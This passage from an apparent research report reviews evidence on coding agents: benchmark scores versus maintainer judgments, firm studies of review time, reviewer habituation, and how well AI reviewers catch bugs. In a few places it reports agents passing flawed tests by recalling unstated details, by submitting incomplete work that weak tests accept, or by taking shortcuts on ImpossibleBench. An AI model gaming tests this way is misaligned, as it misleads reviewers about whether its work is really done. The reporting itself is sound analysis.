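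Fable's score of 49.1% is the share of its patches that clear every blocker multiplied by the average fraction of points those patches earn. If those patches earned 80% of the points on average, about 61% of all its patches would have cleared every blocker (0.491 / 0.80). A maintainer could therefore merge at least 49.1% of the patches, and up to about half contained something a maintainer would refuse.

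Spending more on the agent did not reliably raise its score. Franzen reports that Fable averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" effort setting and $44.70 at the maximum, where it scored lower than at the setting just below.

The scores warrant some caution. The bar may be higher than the one projects apply, because in 80% of the tasks Cognition's reference solution differs from the code the project merged. Cognition also has a stake in the results because it sells a coding agent. Its head of research, who co-wrote the benchmark, endorses an earlier Fable model in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). The grading is also hard for outsiders to check, because Lu and colleagues kept the tasks private so that models could not train on them.

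FrontierCode is also a poor guide to how much test results differ from maintainers' judgments. In June 2026, according to the news site The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which grades with tests, and 29.3% on FrontierCode. But the lower score seems to come from FrontierCode's 50 hardest tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on those tasks and 51.8% on the full set of 150. METR's comparison is more informative because METR applied both tests and maintainer review to the same patches.

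### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject code that does what the developer asked. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem report. In one problem, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer had chosen and the report didn't include, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. Other tests required extra work. For example, one report described a single bug, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

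The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, although The Decoder reported it for the whole benchmark. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. That is a minimum, since OpenAI did not audit the rest, and it already exceeds Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

This weakens METR's assumption that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. Suppose the tests wrongly failed a patch on 16% of the problems, and maintainers would have accepted these patches as often as the ones that passed. The adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15. But the 39% acceptance rate for passing patches would not change, because it excludes failing patches.

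OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce at least one human repair in detail from memory. A model trained on a repair may use the unmentioned function name and pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found similar problems there. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while AI agents working with a researcher counted 200. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers found that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was that the tests accepted incomplete repairs, while the agents put that figure at 4.1%.

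The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must consist of broken tasks that the model passed, presumably by guessing or remembering unstated details, or by submitting incomplete work that weak tests accepted.

### What a passing test tells a reviewer

In METR's sample, a maintainer could expect to accept about 23% of all agent patches and 39% of those that passed the tests. Tests are therefore good at removing bad patches, but passing them is weak evidence that a patch is ready to merge. A reviewer would need to read about 2.5 passing agent patches to find one to merge unchanged, compared with about 1.5 human patches.

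Current models would probably do better than 39%. But passing tests means less in everyday work than in METR's study, because agents can usually see the project's tests and fit their code to them. A team could measure its own rate by recording how often reviewers request changes to agent patches that pass every test.

Reviewers gain little by rechecking what the tests already cover. The faults in METR's study and in FrontierCode were outside that coverage. They concerned whether the patch solves the whole problem, whether the same bug exists in similar code, and what else depends on the changed lines.

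A failed test is also worth checking before the developer asks the agent to try again. If the test is wrong, an agent told to make it pass is in much the same position as those in ImpossibleBench, which could succeed only by taking a shortcut.

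## Review time at firms that adopt coding agents: the Harvard and NBER studies

METR's maintainers judged patches for problems that their projects had already solved, so no release depended on how fast they worked. In a company, review takes time from engineers' other work, and customers can't use a change until someone approves it. Two groups of economists found that when developers used agents, code output rose much more than finished software did. The study of firms also found that reviewers took longer over pull requests and sent more of them back.

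### Comparing firms before and after adoption

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, whose software helps managers track engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million recorded events between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include edits saved on GitHub, calendar meetings, and progress on tasks in Jira, a program teams use to list and assign work. These records let Chen and Stratton follow work from the first edit to the finished feature.

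They used staggered difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm opens 100 pull requests a month before it adopts agents and 130 afterwards, while a firm without agents goes from 100 to 108 over the same months. The method attributes 22 of the first firm's 30 extra pull requests to the agents, because it assumes the other 8 would have come anyway. Because firms adopted agents at different times, a late adopter can serve as the comparison for an early one.

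The assumption would fail if firms bought agents just as they were about to speed up for some other reason. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing is closer to accidental, because a purchase has to get through security checks, legal approval and a pilot, and the time this takes varies widely between firms. That seems reasonable, but the estimated effect of agents also includes the effect of anything else a firm changes at the same time, such as its rules for approving code.

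### More code, and a little more finished work

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier AI assistants, which suggested code as the developer typed or answered questions in a chat, had much smaller effects. Only their 9% effect on commits was statistically significant.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting resolved Jira issues, which a team closes once the code is running for users, and completed "epics", which are whole projects or features. Both rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but by no more than chance could explain. The estimates rule out a rise of more than 12%. A count could miss a gain if teams had used agents to take on bigger issues, so Chen and Stratton also predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found that the average predicted time didn't change.

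Firms did not clearly reduce staff either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but the estimate for engineers is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November 2026, with data up to August. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the new version finds a 13.7% rise in resolved issues, which Chen and Stratton call borderline. The August version had ruled out a rise that large. The added months include newer agents, but the set of firms also changed, so it is hard to tell which caused the difference. The claim that agents produce no measurable increase in finished work now looks too strong, but the increase is still less than a third of the 44% rise in code.

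The detailed review figures for the August version come from Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the paper. Review slowed in both versions.

| Effect of adopting agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
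| Resolved Jira issues | Not significant | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Review time per pull request | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

### Worse drafts, or just more of them?

In the August version, the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes also rose, from 13% to 25%, while the average size of a pull request did not change significantly. Reviewers therefore probably did not slow down simply because they had more to read.

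A hypothetical firm handled 100 pull requests a month before it adopted agents, and reviewers requested changes on 13 of them. After adoption, it handles 123 a month, and reviewers request changes on 25% of them, or about 31.

| Pull requests per month | Before agents | After, at the old rate | After, at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 123 | 123 |
| Sent back for changes | 13 | 16 | 31 |
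| Approved without requested changes | 87 | 107 | 92 |

Higher volume alone would have added 3 rejected drafts a month, and the higher rejection rate accounts for the other 15. Larger pull requests could have given reviewers more to object to even if each line was as good as before, but that explanation is unlikely because pull request size was stable. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites 2025 records from the analytics firm Faros AI in which review time rose by 91%. Size is a more plausible cause there, since the average pull request grew by 154%.

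The number of pull requests that passed review without requested changes rose by only about 6%, from 87 to 92. This is a rough calculation from averages across firms, and most rejected drafts probably get merged eventually. Still, it suggests how a firm could write 30% more code but finish little more work.

The rise in comments is weaker evidence of poor drafts, because AI reviewers wrote some of the comments. Pipeline Mag reports that AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If that share applies to firms after adoption, and those firms had no AI comments before, then every 100 comments before adoption became 135 after it, about 31 from AI tools and 104 from people. Human comments per pull request would barely have increased. AI reviewers are a less likely explanation for the extra change requests. They appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, so they could not account for the whole 12-point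 rise. To account for even half of it, they would have had to request changes on more than half of the pull requests they reviewed.

### Did firms tighten their rules?

Reviewers may also have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company had begun requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-written commits caused outages. The project had only one senior engineer who could approve changes, and that person got to the junior's work about once a week. If many firms introduced such rules when they adopted agents, reviews would take longer and more drafts might come back, even if the drafts were as good as before. Chen and Stratton's method would count these changes as effects of the agents.

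Only one of the 21 interviews directly supports this explanation. A rule about who may approve a change also explains long waits better than it explains objections to the code, although a senior engineer may well notice more faults. And this company adopted its rule in response to bad code, so the stricter review was partly due to poor quality.

Maintainers in METR's study rejected 61% of the agent patches that had passed the tests and 32% of the human ones. They did not know which patches came from agents, so a special rule for AI code cannot explain the difference. The models were older and the setting was artificial, but the ratio is close to the near-doubling that Chen and Stratton found.

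The second study, by Demirer and colleagues, found a similar gap between code and finished software. Pipeline Mag argues that this also makes it harder to explain the gap by policy alone. That argument is weak because the study did not measure change requests, and strict approval rules could produce the same gap.

The extra change requests probably come mainly from worse drafts, and at some firms also from stricter rules. Comparing agent and human pull requests at the same firm, under the same approval rules, would test this better, as would comparing firms that changed their rules with firms that didn't.

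### Waiting time and active review time

A pull request can take three days to approve because it sat unopened for two and a half days, or because the reviewer found problems in the first hour and spent the following days arguing about them. Both delay the firm's work, but the wait uses almost none of the reviewer's time, so only the second delay is part of the cost of verifying, *V*.

The November version of Chen and Stratton's paper separates the wait for a reviewer from the active review. Woodruff reports that the wait rose by 59.9% and the active review took 58.5% longer. The total time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, slightly less than either part, so the three figures probably cover slightly different sets of pull requests.

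More volume could explain the longer wait by itself, because queues grow quickly when a reviewer is busy. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten pull requests in a 40-hour week and receives six. In a simple queueing model with random arrivals and review times, each one waits about 6 hours on average:

average wait = (arrivals / capacity) / (capacity − arrivals) = (6 / 10) / (10 − 6) = 0.15 weeks

If pull requests arrive 23% more often, at 7.4 a week, the average wait nearly doubles to about 11 hours, even though each one is as easy to review as before. Firms can reduce this effect by having more people review code. In the August version, the share of workers who reviewed code rose by 14%.

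A longer queue alone should not raise active review time, so the 58.5% increase is better evidence that each pull request needed more work or that reviewers had become stricter.

The 58.5% rise in active review time probably far overstates the increase in the work of reviewing each pull request. GitHub records when a reviewer comments or approves, but not how long the reviewer spends reading, so an "active" review can include a night's sleep or an afternoon in which the author fixes the code. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimate that review labour rose by 43.4%, while coding labour fell by 22.7%. Since pull requests rose by 35.7%, review labour per pull request would have risen by only about 6% (1.434 / 1.357). If it had risen as much as active review time, total review labour would have more than doubled (1.357 × 1.585 = 2.15). The labour estimate may rest on different assumptions,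 so the 6% is only a rough guide.

Hiring more reviewers would help less than it might seem. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, whereas a new employee would need time to learn what else depends on the changed lines.

The extra review may have kept faults from reaching users. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents. Woodruff had expected reviewers to approve agent code with little scrutiny, and now thinks the bottleneck shows that review is working. Jellyfish likewise announced, based on a preliminary version of the research covering 500 companies, that code quality did not seem to be suffering. These findings are compatible with the rise in change requests if code is now worse when it enters review but no worse when it leaves.

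But a count of bug reports leaves out latent defects, and a silent failure in a billing system could take more than a year to appear in Jira. The paper also has no data on outages, as Woodruff points out, and firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more careful than most. The results are still some evidence that the cost of escaped defects, *E*, did not rise sharply.

### From commits to releases

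*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, follows individual developers instead of firms. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, and covers more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026.

Some developers who appear not to use agents may be using AI tools privately, so comparing them with agent users would be misleading. Demirer and colleagues instead matched each new user with someone who had been active in the same calendar week one year earlier and had similar activity over the previous 12 weeks. For example, a developer who first used an agent in March 2026 would be matched with one from March 2025. The researchers then compared what each developer did next, a design called a matched event study.

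People also tend to try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding, which alone could make the tool look effective. To limit this, Demirer and colleagues required each adopter's match to be similarly active on the day of adoption. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI, to check that the method did not find large effects where there should be none. These steps are not as good as assigning agents at random, but the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and the effects grew around the launch of major new models.

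Autocomplete tools raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The gains shrank at each later stage.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files edited | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
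| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. Pipeline Mag also reports a 30% rise in releases, but it gives larger increases for commits (240%) and projects (80%) and a sample of more than 500,000 developers, perhaps from a later version of the study.

These effects on code are much larger than those Chen and Stratton found. One reason is that Chen and Stratton counted every worker at a firm from the date it adopted agents, including people who rarely used them. Demirer and colleagues measured the effect on people who had started using the tools. They found a larger effect among developers who had previously been less active.

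Review cannot explain the whole decline, because the steepest fall, from 17.3 times the lines to 3.9 times the files, happens before a colleague sees the code. Someone still has to decide what to build, fit the pieces together and choose when to release. A developer with an agent can write a new feature in an afternoon but may not need a new version of the program that week.

Demirer and colleagues also did not measure code quality directly. They used ratings and downloads from four app marketplaces as indirect signs of it. The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and more mildly on Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The data also leave out most software that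 companies write for their own use, which Chen and Stratton's records are more likely to include.

### Why ten times the code yields only a quarter more software

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the current one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well plentiful code can make up for scarce human effort. If σ is above 1, a team can largely make up for a shortage of reviewers by producing more code. If σ is zero, code and effort are useful only in fixed proportions, just as a second lorry is useless without a second driver. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

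Suppose agents multiply the amount of code by *A* while human effort stays fixed. Output at the next stage is then multiplied by:

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is the weight of code in the next stage's output. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If code and human effort have equal weight, θ is 0.5, and ten times the code gives:

[0.5 × 10⁻³ + 0.5]^(−1/3) = 0.5005^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

With ten times the code, output rises by 26%. Doubling the code would already raise it by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only about 26%, because the term with *A* shrinks towards zero and leaves 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. But once the team has ten times the code, 10% more human effort raises output by almost another 10%.

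A second stage with the same weights would cut the gain again, from 26% to about 10%. A tool that helps at a later stage can therefore be worth more than one that writes code faster.

The equal weights are illustrative. If code had a weight of 0.9, the ceiling for one stage would be about 2.15 times the original output instead of 1.26. The assumption that human effort is fixed is also a simplification, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, because developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Chen and Stratton's estimates suggest that firms moved labour toward review.

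Another assumption in the model is that agent output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it. Suppose an agent opens 40 pull requests a week, and a developer has ten hours to review them and can review two an hour. Only 20 count, and that number would stay the same if the agent opened 80. If better drafts let the developer review three an hour, 30 would count. Shortcuts lower the number, because a reviewer needs longer to find a fault that the tests have missed.

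Real teams can exceed this limit by merging agent code without human review, as Agarwal and colleagues found many doing in mid-2025. This reduces *V*, but the team has to accept a larger *E*. The limit therefore applies only to reviewed software, and neither study's data show how much of the software was carefully reviewed.

### The pressure to review faster

Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. Woodruff reports that in their model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises 341.4%. The exact figures deserve little weight because they depend on how fast agents improve and on the assumption that the bottleneck stays where it is. But any firm that finds the comparison even roughly convincing has a strong reason to speed up review.

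It could do so by asking for smaller changes and clearer explanations, or by checking agent drafts before they reach a colleague. It could also let more changes through automatically or set reviewers a target approval time. Woodruff points out that each of these would lower the approval time on a manager's dashboard, even if reviewers understood less of what they approved.

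## Whether reviewers keep checking: 400 reviewers of agent code

Reviewers may check agent code less carefully once they have seen a lot of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent pull requests. They approved more and commented less as they gained experience, but it is much harder to say whether they had become careless.

### What changed with experience

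The reviews come from AIDev, a public dataset of agent pull requests to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Each of the 400 reviewers reviewed at least ten such pull requests during seven months of 2025, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
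| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Commented without a verdict | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments (attached to specific lines) per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

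The 14.5-point rise in approvals overstates the change in a typical reviewer. The average reviewer's approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of their reviews to 36.6% in the second. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. The median reviewer wrote only 17 reviews, so each tenth contains just one or two. GitHub also lets people review the same pull request several times, and the final review is often the approval. A reviewer's last review is therefore more likely to be an approval than their first, even if their standards never change. That could explain part of the gap between the first and last tenths, although approvals had already begun to rise by the middle tenths.

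### Trust, workload or habit

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that agent code is usually sound (earned trust), had too much to review (workload), or got used to approving (habit).

A growing workload, which the longer delays suggest, probably doesn't explain the rise in agent approvals alone. Reviewers who approved agent code just to clear a backlog would probably have approved more human code too. But in the same projects, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent pull requests rose from 30.7% to about 39%. Yu and colleagues also found no clear link between how long a pull request waited and whether the reviewer approved it. Workload could still contribute if busy reviewers skim only the agents' code.

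Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the best explanation. Their main evidence is that comments fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most. Reviewers whose rate rose by more than 10 points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate was steady did not cut back. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust agents would have inspected the code as closely as before. This evidence is weak because comments usually point out problems, so a careful reviewer would also have approved more and commented less if the code had improved.

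The agents received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have had good reason to trust them more. Yu and colleagues tried to separate a reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approvals better than the date did. But the two are hard to separate, because a person's twentieth review always comes after their tenth. Reviewers who handled several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts, between 9 and 10 points. An improvement in just one agent is therefore unlikely to explain the change, but all three could have improved together.

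The study cannot settle the question because it has no measure of code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. Among reviews that gave a verdict, 71% were approvals in the first tenth and 88% in the last, so rejections fell from 29 to 12 per hundred verdicts. Suppose that 36 of the first hundred changes were faulty and that reviewers rejected only faulty ones. Two very different histories would then produce the same approval record:

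| Per 100 verdicts | First tenth | Last tenth, if the code improved | Last tenth, if reviewers grew careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 36 | 15 | 36 |
| Share of faulty changes caught | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| Rejected | 29 | 12 | 12 |
| Faulty but approved | 7 | 3 | 24 |

The number of escaped faults fell by more than half if the code improved, but more than tripled if reviewers grew careless. Researchers could find out which happened by planting known faults in pull requests early and late in a reviewer's experience, or by tracing later bugs back to the reviews that missed them.

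Agarwal and colleagues found that unreviewed merges had fallen by early 2026, which suggests more oversight. They note that this conflicts with Yu and colleagues' results, but both could be right if more pull requests now get a review and each review is lighter. Many of these reviews are also not independent, since the developer who launched the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, compared with 21.5% of human ones.

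### Duplicated code and friendly reviewers

Even an attentive reviewer can easily miss duplicated code, like the shop's copied price list, because the screen shows the changed lines but not an older function elsewhere in the project that already does the same job.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this kind of duplication in 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source Python project. They used a model that converts each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. They then compared every new function *f* with every existing function *g* and gave each pull request the highest similarity they found:

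redundancy score = max over *f* and *g* of cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*))

The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Huang and colleagues excluded functions that a developer had only moved or renamed. However, a pull request with ten new functions has ten chances of a high score, so agents could score higher partly because they add more functions. The result comes from one project.

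Reviewers did not seem to mind. Huang and colleagues used a model to label the emotions in review comments from 3,858 pull requests. Comments on agent code were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on human code showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant and lets technical debt build up unnoticed.

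That conclusion goes beyond their evidence. They measured duplication in one project and emotions across many, so did not show that reviewers reacted warmly to the duplicated code itself. The emotion model was also trained on general English. Reviewers may also see no point in getting angry with a bot.

### What reviewers say they check

Reviewers themselves describe being stricter with agents. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human and agent pull requests. This appears to be the same survey as in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*

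| Stated practice | Human code | Agent code |
|---|---|---|
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks a change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Pauses review if nobody clearly owns the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

With human code, respondents said they spent the most time understanding the author's intent from the description. With agent code, they put complex logic first, followed by tests of risky behaviour and the surrounding code. Running the code themselves rose the most in the ranking. They used about three methods for each kind of code.

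Agent code takes extra work to review because the reviewer has to reconstruct evidence that a human author could normally supply. If an agent reports that its tests pass, the reviewer may have to work out what the agent assumed, whether the tests exercise the risky part of the code, and whether they ran in realistic conditions. Of the 158 respondents who explained why agent code was harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project or its constraints. One complained that there was no author's intent to refer to when something looked wrong.

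These answers are hard to reconcile with the rising approvals in 2025. Respondents may have described the standard they aim for rather than what they do when busy, and the survey's questions prompted them to contrast the two kinds of code. Experiments suggest that knowing an AI wrote the code has little effect by itself. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) gave each participant four pieces of code with randomly assigned AI-use labels, and found that the code author's seniority biased reviews but the AI label did not. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers judged proposed edits. The AI label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect edits when the code was complex.

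### The case for letting AI review

If human review is slow and possibly getting weaker, a team could hand it to another agent. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), a position paper with no new data, argues that most teams should. It names four purposes of review (finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes) and argues that agents can serve each one faster and more cheaply. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and Monperrus thinks the defects that only a person would catch no longer justify that time.

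Monperrus is especially critical of the arrangement most firms have adopted, in which agents write code and people must approve it. People cannot keep up with the volume, so they approve code that looks right and passes its tests, and the firm pays for reviews that give little assurance. Monperrus would have an independent agent review routine changes and have people review only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

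Although the criticism of hurried human review is persuasive, the evidence that agents are ready to replace it is weaker. That evidence includes their high scores on SWE-bench, but maintainers in METR's study rejected most of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared how developers responded to human and AI reviewers in 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers suggested, but only 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. AI reviewers made far more suggestions (88,011 against 25,673), so each group contributed roughly 14,500 adopted changes. Developers had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they adopted, compared with fewer than two from people.

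AI reviewers were wrong less often than the low adoption rate of their suggestions might imply. Zhong and colleagues studied 383 of the rejected suggestions and judged 28.7% to be incorrect. In another 24.0%, the AI reviewer had found a real problem, but the developer fixed it in a different way.

AI reviewers also did little to spread knowledge. More than 95% of their comments were about defects or code improvements. Human reviewers asked about the purpose of the change in 31% of conversations about human code and 17% of those about agent code. Monperrus suggests that agents could write explanations for the team instead, but a question such as "Why are we removing this?" also makes the author reconsider the change.

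### How many faults AI reviewers catch

Adoption rates don't measure the faults that a reviewer never mentions. To measure those, researchers need changes they already know are faulty. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such changes from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and developers found it only afterwards in the rest. An AI reviewer succeeded if its five most serious findings included the known bug.

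Claude Opus 5 did best, catching 71.9% of the bugs at about $3 per review. Yang and colleagues compare this with 50% for people. They drew half the bugs from those that people had caught, so the 50% is not a measured human catch rate.

Two other studies found lower rates. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested older models on 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and advised teams not to let AI reviewers decide what to merge. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* is the most relevant to shortcuts because it used agent-written patches that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones.

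| Faults to find | Reviewer | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that people caught before the merge (Yang) | Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% |
| Bugs discovered after the merge (Yang) | Claude Opus 5 | 64.2% |
| Bugs discovered after the merge (Yang) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.4% |
| SWE-bench bugs traced to an earlier change (Pereira) | Best systems, using GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | about 33% |
| SWE-bench bugs traced to an earlier change (Pereira) | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |
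| Agent patches that passed weak tests (*How Much Effort*) | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% |
| Agent patches that passed weak tests (*How Much Effort*) | Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 33% |

Newer models explain much of the difference between the first two studies, since Opus 4.6 did about as well on Yang and colleagues' post-merge bugs as the best systems did in Pereira and colleagues' study. Judges rated 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, yet it missed more than 90% of the known bugs, so useful comments don't show that a reviewer catches most bugs.

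The 55% for agent patches comes from only 55 wrong patches, all for the web framework Django. For 32 of them, the stricter test may have checked something the bug report didn't require, so the reviewer may have been right to accept some of those patches. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes an AI review tool. Across three models and three effort settings, the reviewers rejected correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

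A firm will probably see lower rates on its own code. When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on two large company codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs in the company code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on bug fixes. They were relatively better at spotting severe bugs, while people were relatively better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain.

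### Do the writer and the reviewer miss the same faults?

If an agent misreads a request, a reviewer that runs on a similar model may misread it the same way and approve code that matches the misreading. This is plausible because Mehta found that GPT-5 often made the same mistake in all five attempts at a task. Monperrus acknowledges this risk for security flaws and proposes specialised reviewers. For missed defects in general, Monperrus recommends requiring several independent agents, perhaps based on different models, to agree before a merge.

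Yang and colleagues' results suggest that extra AI reviewers add much less than one might hope. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 49.0% of the bugs discovered after the merge. If three reviews by the model missed bugs independently of one another, at least one of them would catch 87%:

1 − (1 − 0.49)³ ≈ 0.87

Yang and colleagues had an agent combine three reviews by the same model, and the combined review caught 53.6% of the bugs. With reviews by three different models from Anthropic and OpenAI, it caught 52.8%. The combining agent may have dropped some correct findings, and only the top five findings counted, but the shortfall is so large that the reviewers must have missed many of the same bugs.

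Shared training is one possible cause, but these bugs may also be hard for everyone to find, since people had missed them too. None of these studies compares how often a model catches its own faults with how often it catches another model's. The GitHub review conversations can't provide that comparison either, because only 928 of the 278,790 involved an AI reviewer and agent-written code, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing its own work.

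Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they trust the same misleading text. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both said what the code was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model endorsed it. Running the code is a good defence against this, but AI reviewers ran it in only about 8% of their steps. In another project, Opus 5 built a small test program that proved a required file was missing from the finished software.

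People and AI reviewers overlap less. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. If the two had missed entirely different kinds of bug, the second figure would have been the higher one, and if they had missed exactly the same bugs, it would have been zero. For a human catch rate of *h*, these results imply that a person and Opus 5 together would catch:

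*h* + (1 − *h*) × 0.64

A person who catches 30% of bugs alone would catch about 75% with the AI reviewer, and one who catches 70% would catch about 89%. No study here measures *h* for agent code, so any estimate of the cost of missed faults has to assume a value for it. The 0.64 figure comes from changes made between 2015 and 2026, many of them written before coding agents existed, and is probably too high for company code.

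The formula also assumes that people review as carefully with an AI reviewer as without one. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who were given AI reviews focused on the places the AI had flagged. They found a larger number of minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

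## What later maintainers inherit: three studies of AI-written code

When a team merges a change, later developers inherit any faults the reviewers missed and any untidy code they let through. Three studies have tried to measure how much this burdens later work, and their results seem to conflict. Projects that adopted an AI coding tool became more complex, and the complexity appeared to slow development. Over a fifth of the problems that AI-written code introduced into thousands of projects remained when researchers last checked. Yet in an experiment, developers who took over AI-assisted code changed it about as quickly as those who took over ordinary code.

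### A short burst of speed

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 open-source projects that, between January 2024 and March 2025, adopted Cursor, a code editor whose AI assistant can edit many files at once. A project counted as an adopter from the month a Cursor settings file first appeared in its history. Most of the projects were small, with a median of three contributors.

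Like Chen and Stratton, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, so they attributed to Cursor only the changes beyond those in similar projects over the same months. They matched the adopters with 1,380 projects that used the same programming language and had followed a similar path for six months. They used the projects that had not adopted Cursor to predict what each adopter's later months would have looked like without it.

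In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted. The gain disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, lines added rose by 29% on average, but the number of commits hardly changed. Static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow and rises when a program nests one condition or loop inside another.

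Most of the extra warnings were probably minor. In a sample of 195,010 warnings, adopters had about 21 more naming warnings and 15 more style warnings a month, but only two more about faulty logic and two more about security. Warnings about outdated or misused functions became less common. He and colleagues could not recover every warning, so the sample is a better guide to which kinds of problem increased than to the size of the increases.

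The rises in warnings and complexity are less certain than the burst of speed. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods, and only the result for lines added held up under all three:

| Effect of adopting Cursor | Main method | Two-way fixed effects | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
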